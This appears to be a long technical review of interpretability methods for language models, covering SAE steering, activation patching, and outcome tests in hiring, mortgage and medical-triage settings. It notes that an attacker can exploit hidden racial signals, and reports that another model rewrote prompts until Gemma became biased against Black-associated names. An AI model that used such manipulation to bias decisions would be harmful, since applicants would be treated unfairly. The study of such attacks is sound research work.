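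Later work got better steering results from SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that SAEs had performed poorly because their latents were badly labeled. They matched latents to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, kept at most the 50 best matches for each site, and chose a separate strength for each latent. Several sites yielded latents that steered Gemma-2 9B about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, though still not as well as prompts. Because they kept only the best matches, the result doesn't cover every concept that someone might want to steer. They still regard steering as controlled damage that makes a model less useful in production.

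Instruction training prepares a model for tasks like the one in *AxBench*, working a topic into an answer. Ignoring something the model has already read is much harder, so the *AxBench* results don't show that a company should simply tell its screener to be fair. Christian and Mazor found that both of their models still favoured Black people under each of three instructions meant to prevent it. Karvonen and Marks kept the anti-bias instructions in their edited runs, so they compared the prompt plus an edit with the prompt alone, and on that task the edit achieved something the prompt had not.

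Comparing an edit with a prompt matters most to someone deciding whether to adopt the edit. It has little bearing on whether the model uses the feature, because a screener can depend on a gender feature even when a sentence in the prompt would control its output better than the edit.

### Why similar features can have different effects

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) repeated Anthropic's basic method on Llama 3.1 with openly available SAEs. The researchers could extract features and steer with them, but the effects depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context. They also had trouble telling apart features with similar themes.

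Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary notes, describes a model that had two active features that both seemed to stand for "green" when it was asked the colour of grass. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "red", and inhibiting the other changed nothing. The second feature connected mainly to later features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green, inhibiting that feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

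The researchers then made ten groups of three to five lookalike features, where only one feature in each group steered the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the right feature's average rank was 0.446 when Claude was given the usual descriptions, based on the texts that activate a feature and the words it promotes. Adding each feature's connections to later features improved the average to 0.355. The gain is modest and the test was small, but the two green features imply that removing a "female applicant" latent from the screener might leave D unchanged but alter the pronouns in a written summary of Maria's application.

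### Why removing a feature can understate its role

If a feature has a duplicate, removing one copy may change nothing, as in the earlier example where either a name or a career break was enough for a rejection. Transformers easily create duplicates. If a researcher projects gender out at the last position in layer 10, an attention block in layer 11 can copy gender information back from earlier positions, such as those containing "Maria" or "women's football team". Editing every position in every layer, as Karvonen and Marks did, prevents this but increases the risk of damage. Even that edit removes only one direction per attribute in each layer, and the model may hold more information about gender in other directions or in a nonlinear form.

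Later components may also compensate for a removal. Suppose an early component subtracts 1 from D for women. A later component normally does nothing, but subtracts 0.8 when the candidate is a woman and the first penalty is missing. The early component accounts for the entire penalty in the unedited run, yet removing it raises D by only 0.2. To check for this, the researcher can hold the later component at its value from the unedited run and repeat the removal, which now raises D by the full 1. *ObserverBench* (2026) notes that interactions between internal components can hide or inflate the effects that patching measures.

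The mortgage study by Tripathy and Buckmann gives some indirect evidence that later layers suppress a signal in practice. They gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. Approval rates and the model's confidence were about the same for both groups. But the average difference between the two groups' activations grew from layer to layer almost until the end. Adding this difference to the middle layers could reverse nearly all decisions, while adding it to later layers often had little effect. Tripathy and Buckmann infer that the model keeps amplifying the racial signal while learning to stop it from affecting the decision.

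To test whether the late signal was only noise, they took the difference from layers 40 to 46 and added it at layer 24, where it strongly affected decisions. This is evidence that the late signal still contains something the middle layers respond to, but it is weaker evidence of suppression. The late difference is a longer vector than layer 24's own, and they used the same multipliers for both, so the late one also made a larger edit. Edits near the end of a network can also fail simply because few layers remain to act on them. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) left out a layer of a smaller Gemma-3 model for this reason, after early trials with only five layers remaining had little effect.

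### Why steering can overstate a feature's role

Tripathy and Buckmann multiplied the racial difference by 5 to 40 before adding it. Their experiment establishes that adding a large enough multiple of the difference can control the decision, but not that race affects decisions on ordinary applications. The unmultiplied difference is already present in every pair of applications, and approval rates were equal, which suggests that race has no such effect.

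The result may still matter for safety, because an attacker can exploit a signal that has no effect in normal use. They also found that another language model could, without openly asking for bias, rewrite the prompt until Gemma became biased against applicants with Black-associated names.

Large pushes are common because they make effects easier to see. Ronge and colleagues describe an Anthropic demonstration in which researchers set a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its maximum observed value. When asked how to get to a nearby grocery store, the model said to walk across the bridge, where before it had just said to walk. Danilov and colleagues pushed features by plus or minus twice their peak activation so that a judge could recognise the effects reliably. The latents in their SAE can't fall below zero, so the negative push produces activations that never occur naturally.

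A network can respond to such values in ways that have nothing to do with its usual computation. Imagine a screener that computes

```
D = 2e − 3 − 10 · max(0, g − 4)
```

where the gender value g is always between −1 and +1 on real CVs. The last term is then zero for everyone, and gender makes no difference. If a researcher pushes g to 5, D drops by 10 and the screener appears to have an enormous bias against women.

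Something like this may have happened in a study that used the same IT CVs as Karvonen and Marks. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, built an "expertise" direction from short statements. They averaged the activations for ones like "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for ones like "I'm just starting to learn about this topic." Pushing the models along it changed how often they recommended hiring:

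| Model | Pushed towards novice | No push | Pushed towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

Fuentes and Mueller also checked whether, without steering, the candidates each model accepted were further along the direction than those it rejected. They were for the Gemma models, but Llama's decisions seemed to depend on other attributes. Yet steering Llama towards "novice" more than halved its hiring rate. The direction can therefore control Llama's recommendations, but there is little sign that it explains them on ordinary CVs.

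In separate experiments on career questions, mentioning a user's race, gender or income could shift the activations along the expertise direction, even when the reading level of the answer hardly changed. The two findings together don't show that demographics affect hiring through perceived expertise, because the demographic shift may be too small to change a decision. The steering result can't settle this, since the size of the push was chosen to produce a visible effect. Researchers can test it by keeping the edit within the natural range, using values that the feature takes on other applicants' CVs.

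## Copying natural feature values between inputs: does the model use the feature?

In patching, a researcher keeps an edit within the natural range by copying the new value from the screener's run on another applicant's CV. If the "female applicant" latent is 3.1 on Maria's CV and 0.2 on Mark's, the researcher can set it to 0.2 during Maria's run and measure how much of the difference between Maria's D and Mark's D this change removes.

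### How patching works

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out a procedure that looks like this for the screener:

1. **Choose a pair.** Take Maria's CV and a copy with Mark's name and pronouns.
2. **Save a value.** Run the screener on Mark's CV and save one internal value. It can be as large as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, or as small as one latent.
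3. **Copy it across.** Run the screener on Maria's CV, overwrite the same value with the saved one, and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. **Compare.** See where the new D falls between the two unedited ones.
5. **Repeat.** Do this for many pairs, and then for other layers and positions.

If the value is the position along a direction v of length 1, the patch leaves the rest of the activation vector alone:

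```
h_new = h_Maria + (v · h_Mark − v · h_Maria) v
```

The choice of pair limits what a patch can detect. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds the parts of a model that process the person. It can't find the parts that represent that the answer should be a country, because they do the same thing in both runs. Likewise, patching between Maria's CV and Mark's can't reveal how the screener handles experience, which is equal on both. Patching is therefore more selective than setting a component to zero, which removes all the information the component carries.

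### Installation, removal and rescue

In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) build three tests on this procedure. Each pair has a target input, where the behaviour is more common, and a comparison input, where it is less common. In their main experiments the behaviour is abstention, which means responding with a claim not to know, a refusal, or doubt that the thing exists, rather than a real answer. The target input is a question about a film, city, song or basketball player unfamiliar to the model, and the comparison input is the same type of question about a familiar one.

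Installation copies the feature's value from the target input into the comparison input, and removal copies the comparison's value into the target. In downstream rescue, the researchers first edit an earlier layer in a way that changes both the feature and the behaviour on the target input. With that edit still in place, they restore the feature's original value in a later layer and measure how much of the original behaviour returns.

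```
natural contrast  =  target − comparison                      (both unedited)
installation      =  (comparison with target's value − comparison) / natural contrast
removal           =  (target − target with comparison's value) / natural contrast
rescue            =  (early edit with feature restored − early edit) / (target − early edit)
```

Each name on the right stands for the average behaviour in that run. Che and Li use the installation fraction as the strength of sufficiency. They use the larger of the removal and rescue fractions as the strength of use, because redundancy can make the effect of removal look weak, and rescue fails when several components have to be restored together.

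Their results for Llama 3.1 8B give a worked example. They averaged the activations for known and unknown names at layer 15, at the last token of the name, and used the difference as a direction. Then they ran 400 pairs:

| Run | Abstentions out of 400 |
|---|---|
| Comparison, unedited | 120 |
| Comparison with the target's value | 280 |
| Target, unedited | 299 |
| Target with the comparison's value | 287 |
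| Target with the early edit | 249 |
| Target with the early edit and the feature restored | 262 |

```
natural contrast  =  299 − 120                    =  179
installation      =  (280 − 120) / 179            =  0.89
removal           =  (299 − 287) / 179            =  0.07
rescue            =  (262 − 249) / (299 − 249)    =  0.26
```

The strength of sufficiency is therefore 0.89 and the strength of use is 0.26.

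### A latent that steers well outside its natural range

Che and Li mainly studied two SAE latents that Javier Ferrando and colleagues had published in 2025. The unknown-entity latent is more active on names that Gemma 2 2B, a small open Google model, doesn't know, and the known-entity latent is more active on names it does know. A name counts as known if the model correctly completes at least two facts about it, and as unknown if the model gets every fact wrong. On 800 held-out names, the unknown-entity latent separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.745, and the known-entity latent with an AUROC of 0.874.

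Che and Li reproduced the original steering evidence that these latents mattered. They added the unknown-entity latent's direction to the residual stream, scaled to about twice the stream's norm, from the name to the end of the prompt. This raised the abstention rate on 400 questions about unknown names from 33% to 79%.

They then took 400 new questions and set the latent to a fixed value at one token, the last one of the name:

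| Value of the latent | Abstention | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited (median 4.8, maximum 31.7) | 37.0% | |
| 15.5, near the 95th percentile of ordinary values | 38.5% | +1.5 points (−1.2 to 4.2) |
| 117.8, the value reached by the published steering | 49.0% | +12.0 points |

The last two rows give the fair comparison because they differ only in the latent's value. The gap between them is 10.5 points (6.4 to 14.6), so most of the effect the latent can have at this token occurs at values nearly four times the highest that Che and Li saw on ordinary questions. Comparing the 46-point rise from steering with the 1.5 points here would be misleading, since the steering also covered more tokens.

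They tested the known-entity latent with aliases. Gemma answers "What genre is *Battlefield Play4Free*?" correctly more often than "What genre is BFP4F?", although both names belong to the same video game. Across 500 such pairs, using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points and also raised the latent's value. Copying the whole residual stream at that token from the common-name run into the rare-name run raised accuracy by 10.6 points (7.2 to 14.0). Copying only the latent's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points (−2.0 to 1.6).

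The whole-stream copy shows that the information was present where the researchers looked, but this latent didn't carry it. However, this may be a hard test for a latent that stands for familiarity. To name the genre, Gemma has to identify which game "BFP4F" is, and a signal that the name is familiar wouldn't be enough for that.

Che and Li also tested whether edits at natural values are too weak to change anything. As a control, they fitted a refusal direction on prompts that differed only in an instruction to answer or to refuse. They then set Gemma's position along that direction to the average for refusals, at one token in one layer. This raised refusals on 100 new prompts by 29 points (18 to 39), so a natural value at a single site can have a large effect.

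### How the representations compare

The full set of results covers the two latents, a known–unknown direction in each of two models, and a group of features for grammatical agreement. The agreement features come from earlier work on Pythia-70M, a very small open model that has to follow "The nurse" with "is" and "The nurses" with "are". There are 147 of them, spread over all six layers. The table gives each fraction with its 95% interval:

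| Representation | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement features, decoder write | 0.95 (0.92 to 0.97) | 0.95 (0.91 to 0.98) | 0.88 (0.81 to 0.93) |
| Agreement features, encoder-matched write | 0.80 (0.77 to 0.83) | 0.98 (0.94 to 1.02) | 0.56 (0.47 to 0.65) |
| Llama direction | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.95) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) |
| Gemma direction | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.42) | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.77) | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.23) |
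| Gemma unknown-entity latent | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29) | not run |
| Gemma known-entity latent | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) | not run |

All four of the latents' intervals include zero, but with only 148 pairs they are also consistent with a moderate role. The known-entity latent could account for more than a third of the contrast on removal. Neither latent had a rescue test, so the strength of use could be higher than the removal figure for both. The Gemma direction, tested on the same 148 pairs, does clearly better than either latent on removal. The latents' weak results therefore probably mean that a single latent captures too little of Gemma's familiarity signal at this token, not that Gemma lacks a usable one.

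The test of the agreement features gave a strong result. Che and Li wrote new test sentences with different nouns because 113 of the 120 rows in the published test set repeated material from the training set. The score for "is" minus the score for "are" averaged −3.2 on plural sentences and +4.1 on singular ones. Copying the feature values from singular sentences into plural ones raised the plural average to +3.7.

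This success is a poor benchmark for the latents, though. The experiment used 147 features instead of one and wrote to every layer, which leaves the model few chances to recover. The sentences in each pair also differed by only one letter, whereas the entity pairs combined a film or city with an unrelated one.

### Why Llama and Gemma show opposite patterns

Adding the "unknown" value to a known name is almost enough to make Llama abstain, but removing it from an unknown name barely affects whether Llama abstains. In Gemma, removing the value from an unknown name greatly reduces abstention, while adding it to a known name has fairly little effect.

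Llama's pattern fits the earlier case in which either a name or a career break was enough for a rejection, and Gemma's fits the case in which both were needed. Heimersheim and Nanda compare the two cases to OR and AND gates, but neither model has to contain an exact gate to produce its pattern. It's enough that other signals keep Llama abstaining without this one, and that Gemma needs other signals as well as this one to start abstaining.

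Llama's other signals may be at later positions in the question. The early edit in the rescue test, at the same token in layer 12, cut abstentions by 50, while removing the direction in layer 15 cut them by 12. Between the two layers, attention may have copied the information to those later positions, which an edit at the name doesn't change. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two edits used different directions and replacement values.

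Che and Li offer another explanation, which they didn't test, that later layers compensate for the removal. Compensation would make Llama's 0.07 and both models' rescue scores too low. On a more direct reading of Gemma's rescue score, the early edit seems to have worked mostly by routes that bypass the direction, since it removed 22 abstentions and restoring the direction brought back only 2.

If the screener's gender direction behaved like Llama's, a researcher could make the screener reject men by replacing their value along that direction with the women's value, but a company that removed the direction at that site would barely change women's interview rate. If it behaved like Gemma's, removing it would raise that rate.

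### The same value, written in different ways

The first two rows of the table concern the same features, values and sentences. They differ only in how the researchers wrote the values into the model.

An SAE's encoder reads a latent along one direction, and its decoder writes it along another. Suppose the residual stream held two numbers, the encoder read a gender latent from the first, and the latent's decoder direction was (0.6, 0.8). To raise the reading by 3, a researcher could add either (3, 0) or five times the decoder direction, which is (3, 4). But if later layers subtract 0.1 times the first number and 0.2 times the second from D, the first edit lowers D by 0.3 and the second lowers it by 1.1.

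In a real SAE, the directions also overlap, so writing 147 values along their decoder directions doesn't produce exactly those 147 readings. Che and Li's decoder write leaves this error uncorrected. Their encoder-matched write instead searches for a change to the residual stream that brings every latent's reading within 0.001 of its target.

The encoder-matched write was more exact than the decoder write but reproduced the behaviour less well. Installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56, while removal stayed about the same. This is because later layers read the residual stream, not the encoder's output. Accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference, since the model preferred the correct verb in 229 of 232 pairs with the decoder write and 230 with the encoder-matched write. However, the average error in the scores was 0.60 with the decoder write and 1.48 with the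 encoder-matched write.

A statement such as "the feature accounts for 95% of the behaviour" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which layers and tokens were edited, how the value was written, and how the behaviour was measured.

### When a patch opens a pathway the model doesn't normally use

Using natural values doesn't guarantee that the model responds in its natural way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how patching along a direction can succeed through a pathway that is silent in ordinary runs. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden numbers:

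```
h = (x, 0, x)
y = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3 = x
```

Only h3 carries information from the input to the output, because h1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and h2 can affect the output but is zero for every input. If we patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction halfway between h1 and h2, which is (1, 1, 0) divided by √2, the hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the x = 5 run, even though h3 hasn't changed. The patch took the difference between the inputs from h1 and wrote part of it into h2, which changed the output.

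Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence that introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model has to continue with "Mary", and it keeps track of which name came first. They used distributed alignment search to find one direction for this in a feedforward network and another in the residual stream. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, where more than 100% means that it came to prefer the wrong one on average:

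| What they patched | Feedforward network | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction from the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that site | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feedforward network, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself. The network has many such directions because it computes 3,072 hidden numbers and then compresses them to 768. Copying all 3,072 numbers across slightly strengthened the right answer. The residual stream is less prone to the problem because everything earlier layers contribute at a position has to pass through it, so none of it can bypass a patch there. Che and Li edited the residual stream, so this particular construction doesn't apply directly to their results.

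Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and consider these effects to be facts about how networks spread information over many numbers. They also object that a good direction can fail the test. Everyone agrees that the three-number network computes its output from h3, yet deleting the part of the h3 direction that can't affect the output lowers the patched result from 5 to 1.8, a loss of 80% of the effect. However, this calculation leaves the trimmed vector at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, restores the full effect for both the good direction and the bad one, so the test can't distinguish them in a network this small.

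They object to the GPT-2 result because the feedforward direction changed the model's answer in only about 4% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to such a task, so a component that halves the model's preference matters even if it seldom changes the answer.

The result in the row for copying all the activations is harder to dismiss. Makelov and colleagues admit that the feedforward network might contain two real signals that cancel out, though they think this is unlikely. Even if it does, the natural difference between the two sentences has almost no net effect through that network. A researcher who wants to claim that a model uses a direction should therefore also patch the whole component that contains it.

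### Natural values in unnatural combinations

The problem also arises outside feedforward networks. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that, for almost any shape that the natural states form, copying one coordinate at a time will eventually create states outside it. For example, suppose that all natural states lie on or within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, and that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are two of them. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre, even though each value occurs in a natural state.

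Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if later layers ignore it and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway. Anyone who claims that the model uses a feature has to consider which pathway produces the effect, though this may not matter to someone who only wants to control the model.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) looked for a way to tell the two apart. They added hidden pathways to four models with up to 7 billion parameters. These pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and Liu and Chen switched them off to see which patches depended on them. In one task, the models had to continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she".

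On the pronoun task, two common measures of how far an edited state lies from natural ones did worse than guessing at detecting patches that succeeded through a hidden pathway, with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46. These patches were, if anything, closer to natural states. Distributed alignment search was especially good at finding the pathways, because it searches for whatever direction changes the answer. When Liu and Chen ran the search with the three more visible kinds of pathway in place, 81% to 100% of its successes on this task went mainly through them.

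Planted pathways can't show how common natural ones are, so Liu and Chen looked at unmodified models. They reran each successful patch while keeping every later neuron within the range it has on ordinary prompts with the same answer. For standard patches, at most 0.8% of successes relied heavily on out-of-range activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose to about 30% on subject–verb agreement when they barred the search from the most obvious directions.

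The 0.8% is only limited reassurance, because the same check can miss wrong-mechanism successes. On the planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of them when individual neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of values was unusual. Still, Che and Li fixed their directions in advance from group averages instead of searching for directions that changed the answer, which should make them less likely to have found a shortcut.

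Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that adding a steering vector almost surely produces a state that no prompt could produce. Roughly, the possible prompts can be listed one by one, so their states are separate points in a continuous space, and shifting one point will almost never land it exactly on another. Even if someone chooses a vector that makes the steered state match a prompt's state at one token, the two almost surely differ at the next.

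So steering a model into some behaviour doesn't show that a user could produce the same internal state with words. We can conclude much less from the theorem about whether a result is misleading, because an unreachable state can still be extremely close to a natural one. Mishra and colleagues leave that question open, along with the effect of the limited precision of stored activations. Their theorem covers adding a vector but not copying a value from another input, so Grant and colleagues' argument is more relevant to patching.

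### One site, one token and small models

A low score can also mean that the patch covered too little. Setting Che and Li's refusal direction to its average for answered prompts, at one token in one layer, lowered refusals by 6 points (2 to 11). Removing the same direction from every layer and position lowered them by 45 points (35 to 55). A researcher who ran only the first test would have concluded that the direction played a minor part in refusal.

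Wu and colleagues found a computation in GPT-2 that is spread out differently, across attention heads. The information about which name came first appears mainly in the ninth layer's attention block, which has 12 heads working in parallel. Patching a direction in any single head never changed the answer. Patching together the two heads that earlier work had identified as responsible changed it in fewer than 20% of cases, and the effect grew as the researchers added the other heads.

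For the screener, it would be sensible to start by copying the whole residual stream at the tokens of the applicant's name and at every later position, and to narrow the patch only after D has moved. If copying everything at a site leaves D unchanged, a low score for one latent there is little evidence about that latent. However, a wide patch changes more than gender if the two CVs differ in other ways, and it can combine more values that never occur together.

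All of these experiments used small models. Che and Li's models have 70 million, 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, and Liu and Chen's largest has 7 billion. Even among these models, two showed opposite patterns for what looks like the same concept at the same layer and token.

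## Outcome tests: does acting on the finding improve results?

A hospital model that sorts patients' messages by urgency might rely on a feature for how calm a message sounds, even though some people write calmly while having a heart attack. It might also have a feature that represents real danger but doesn't affect its advice. The hospital could use that feature to alert a nurse to read the message.

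Patching can't show whether acting on either feature would help patients, so researchers have to test that directly. An outcome test has to count the harm an action does as well as the good. Like a steering experiment, it also has to compare the action with an equally strong random edit and with a simpler alternative, such as a better prompt.

### Trying to correct missed emergencies

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether edits to a model's internals could correct its mistakes in medical triage. They used 400 short patient cases, of which 200 were written by a physician and 200 were messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes. Three physicians judged that 144 cases contained a hazard that required action and 256 were benign. Two open models then wrote advice on each case, and a program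 searched the advice for phrases such as "call 911" or "same day". By this count, Steerling-8B caught 51 of the 144 hazards (35%) and Qwen 2.5 7B caught 65 (45%).

The researchers tried four kinds of edit:

1. **Overwriting concepts.** Steerling is a concept bottleneck model, which routes its computation through named concepts that a user can overwrite, in this case 33,732 medical ones. For each case, the researchers overwrote 20 concepts whose activity differed most between caught and missed hazards.
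2. **Setting SAE latents.** They trained an SAE on Qwen's middle layer and set the 20 latents most associated with hazards to their average values on the hazards that Qwen had caught.
3. **Adding a direction at layer 22.** The direction ran from Qwen's average activations on missed hazards to its average on caught ones. Basu and colleagues call this activation patching, but adding a direction is a form of steering.
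4. **Adding a direction at layer 23.** They built this direction in the same way, at the layer where a probe for hazards had worked best.

The Steerling rows below cover only the physician-written cases.

| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
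| Qwen: hazard latents set to one or two times the average | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: random latents | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: layer 22 direction, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen: layer 22 direction, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: layer 23 direction, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: layer 23 direction, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
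| Qwen: random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The Steerling edit did more harm than good once lost hazards are counted, though it would look like a modest success without them. Editing random concepts did about as well. Strangely, the best setting switched the hazard concepts off. They were barely active to begin with, since 99.92% of all concept activations were below 0.01, so setting 20 of them to zero should hardly matter. Yet the advice changed on 42 of 132 hazards. Random sampling is a likely cause. The unedited models ran at temperature 1, and Basu and colleagues mention switching the randomness off only for the two experiments with directions. A second Steerling run with no edit might have changed as many answers, but they report no such run.

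The SAE result is weak evidence against SAEs. The SAE had 16,384 latents but only 62,662 training activations, fewer than four per latent. On average, 1,455 latents were active at each token, though an SAE should activate only a small number. Information about hazards was spread over 3,695 latents, and the edit set the values of only 20.

Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit, but the outputs would also have stayed the same if the edit never reached the model. The edit included replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, which by itself would normally change at least a few answers. Yet no output changed, even with random latents, whereas a random direction at strength 1 changed the result on 14 hazards. Comparing the next layer's activations with and without the edit would show whether it reached the model.

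The layer 23 direction gave the best result, a net gain of 15 hazards caught. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at strength 10. At strength 5, the real direction had a net gain of 10 hazards and the random one a net loss of 6, so the effect is probably specific to the real direction. But they computed that direction from the same 144 hazards they tested it on. The published results for the edits also leave out the 256 benign cases. A model that called every message an emergency would correct all 79 misses and lose none of its catches, so a gain among hazards can't count as an improvement without a count of false alarms.

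### What the "53-point gap" measures

The probe at layer 23 separated hazards from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982, while Qwen's advice caught 45.1% of hazards. Basu and colleagues subtract the second figure from the first and describe a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions. But the two figures measure different things. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random hazard higher than a random benign case. The 45.1% is sensitivity, the share of hazards caught at one threshold, which doesn't take benign cases into account.

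For yes-or-no answers, AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity (the share of benign cases not flagged). Qwen's specificity was 84.4%, so its answers have an AUROC of about 0.65, and the gap shrinks to 33 points. The probe was right on 96% of cases and Qwen on 70%.

The mix of cases could also have flattered the probe. Physicians' cases supplied 132 of the 144 hazards, and real messages supplied 188 of the 256 benign cases. A classifier that recognised only the source, and called everything physician-written a hazard, would have an AUROC of (132/144 + 188/256) / 2, or 0.83. Basu and colleagues report the probe's results only for the two sources together. Still, an AUROC of 0.982 leaves few mistakes to go round, which limits how badly the probe can have done within either source:

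```
hazard–benign pairs                      144 × 256 = 36,864
pairs ranked wrongly                     1.8%      ≈ 664

pairs with both cases physician-written  132 × 68  = 8,976
if all 664 mistakes fell here            664 / 8,976 = 7%     AUROC 0.93

pairs with both cases real messages      12 × 188  = 2,256
if all 664 mistakes fell here            664 / 2,256 = 29%    AUROC 0.71
```

Even in the worst case, the probe's AUROC on the physician-written cases was about 0.93, compared with only 0.57 for Qwen's own answers, so the source of the cases can't explain the gap. The worst-case AUROC on real messages is much lower, and with only 12 hazards, even a separate AUROC for them would be imprecise.

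It is less clear that the probe reveals what Qwen "knows". A probe already scored 0.96 at layer 0, before most of the network had processed the case. These probes averaged the activations over every token in the case, and at layer 0 that average mostly reflects which words appear. Hazards seem to be recognisable from vocabulary, and the probe learned which words matter from hundreds of physicians' labels, which Qwen did not get. The natural comparison would be a word-counting classifier trained on the same labels. If it also scored 0.96, the probe would mainly show that the cases are easy to sort after some training.

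Some of Qwen's misses may not have been misses either. Because the prompt described the message as shared by a care coordinator, Qwen often wrote phrases such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider", while the program searched for "contact your provider". Using a looser set of phrases reclassified 40 of the 79 missed hazards as caught, raising Qwen's sensitivity from 45% to 73%. Also, 37 of the physician-written hazards concerned privacy or keeping to a prescription, where the right response may not involve an ambulance or a doctor.

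Contrary to what Basu and colleagues argue, applying the same phrase list to edited and unedited runs doesn't guarantee an unbiased comparison. An edit that only changed "the patient's provider" to "your provider" would count as a correction. Even by the looser count, Qwen missed 39 hazards, more than a quarter of them.

A study of newer models suggests that the gap between recognising a problem and acting on it also exists in models other than Qwen. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Acting*, gave models 40 real hospital histories in stages and asked at each stage for the relevant evidence, the patient's current state and the next actions. They scored answers by F1, which penalises both missing and unnecessary items. Across 12 models, the median score was 48% for evidence, 18% for the patient's state and 12% for actions.

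Three physicians did part of the same test, and their lead over the average model grew from 10 points on linking evidence to conclusions, to 13 on the patient's state and 19 on actions. The greater difficulty of choosing actions than finding evidence may therefore not fully explain the models' falling scores. Ding and colleagues studied only the models' outputs, so any internal cause remains unknown.

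### Using a reading as an alarm

Basu and colleagues also suggest leaving the model alone and using the probe as an independent monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person. This doesn't require the use claim. If 12 in 200 messages contain a hazard, and a probe flags 10 of the 12 along with 19 of the 188 benign messages, a nurse finds most of the hazards by reading 29 messages instead of 200. (These rates are invented.)

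The alarm has to work on the messages that the hospital receives, but the study has the least evidence on these, with only 12 real hazards. The alarm also has to be worth the trouble of reading the model's internals. The probe at layer 0 did nearly as well as the one at layer 23, so an ordinary text classifier, which needs no access to the model, might work just as well.

### Teaching chess concepts to grandmasters

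*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which a finding about a model's internals seems to have helped people. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. The researchers searched its activations for chess ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

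When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many continuations and settles on one. Schut and colleagues recorded the activations z⁺ along the chosen line and z⁻ along a worse line, and solved for a direction v that separates them at every step t:

```
minimise    |v_1| + |v_2| + ... + |v_d|
such that   v · z⁺_t  ≥  v · z⁻_t    for every t
```

Minimising the sum keeps most entries of v at zero. For plans meant to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Each solution is a candidate concept, and positions that satisfy the same inequalities become example puzzles.

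Most candidate concepts were useless or already familiar, so they went through two filters. The first used an older version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in a concept's puzzles. It trained on some of the puzzles and then tried new ones, and the concept passed if training improved its results on the new ones. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept a concept only if its direction was easier to reconstruct from activations on AlphaZero's own games than from activations on human games. It removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

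Each grandmaster then worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each round. They solved one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to that set, and solved a new set. Puzzles were assigned to sets at random, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
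| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
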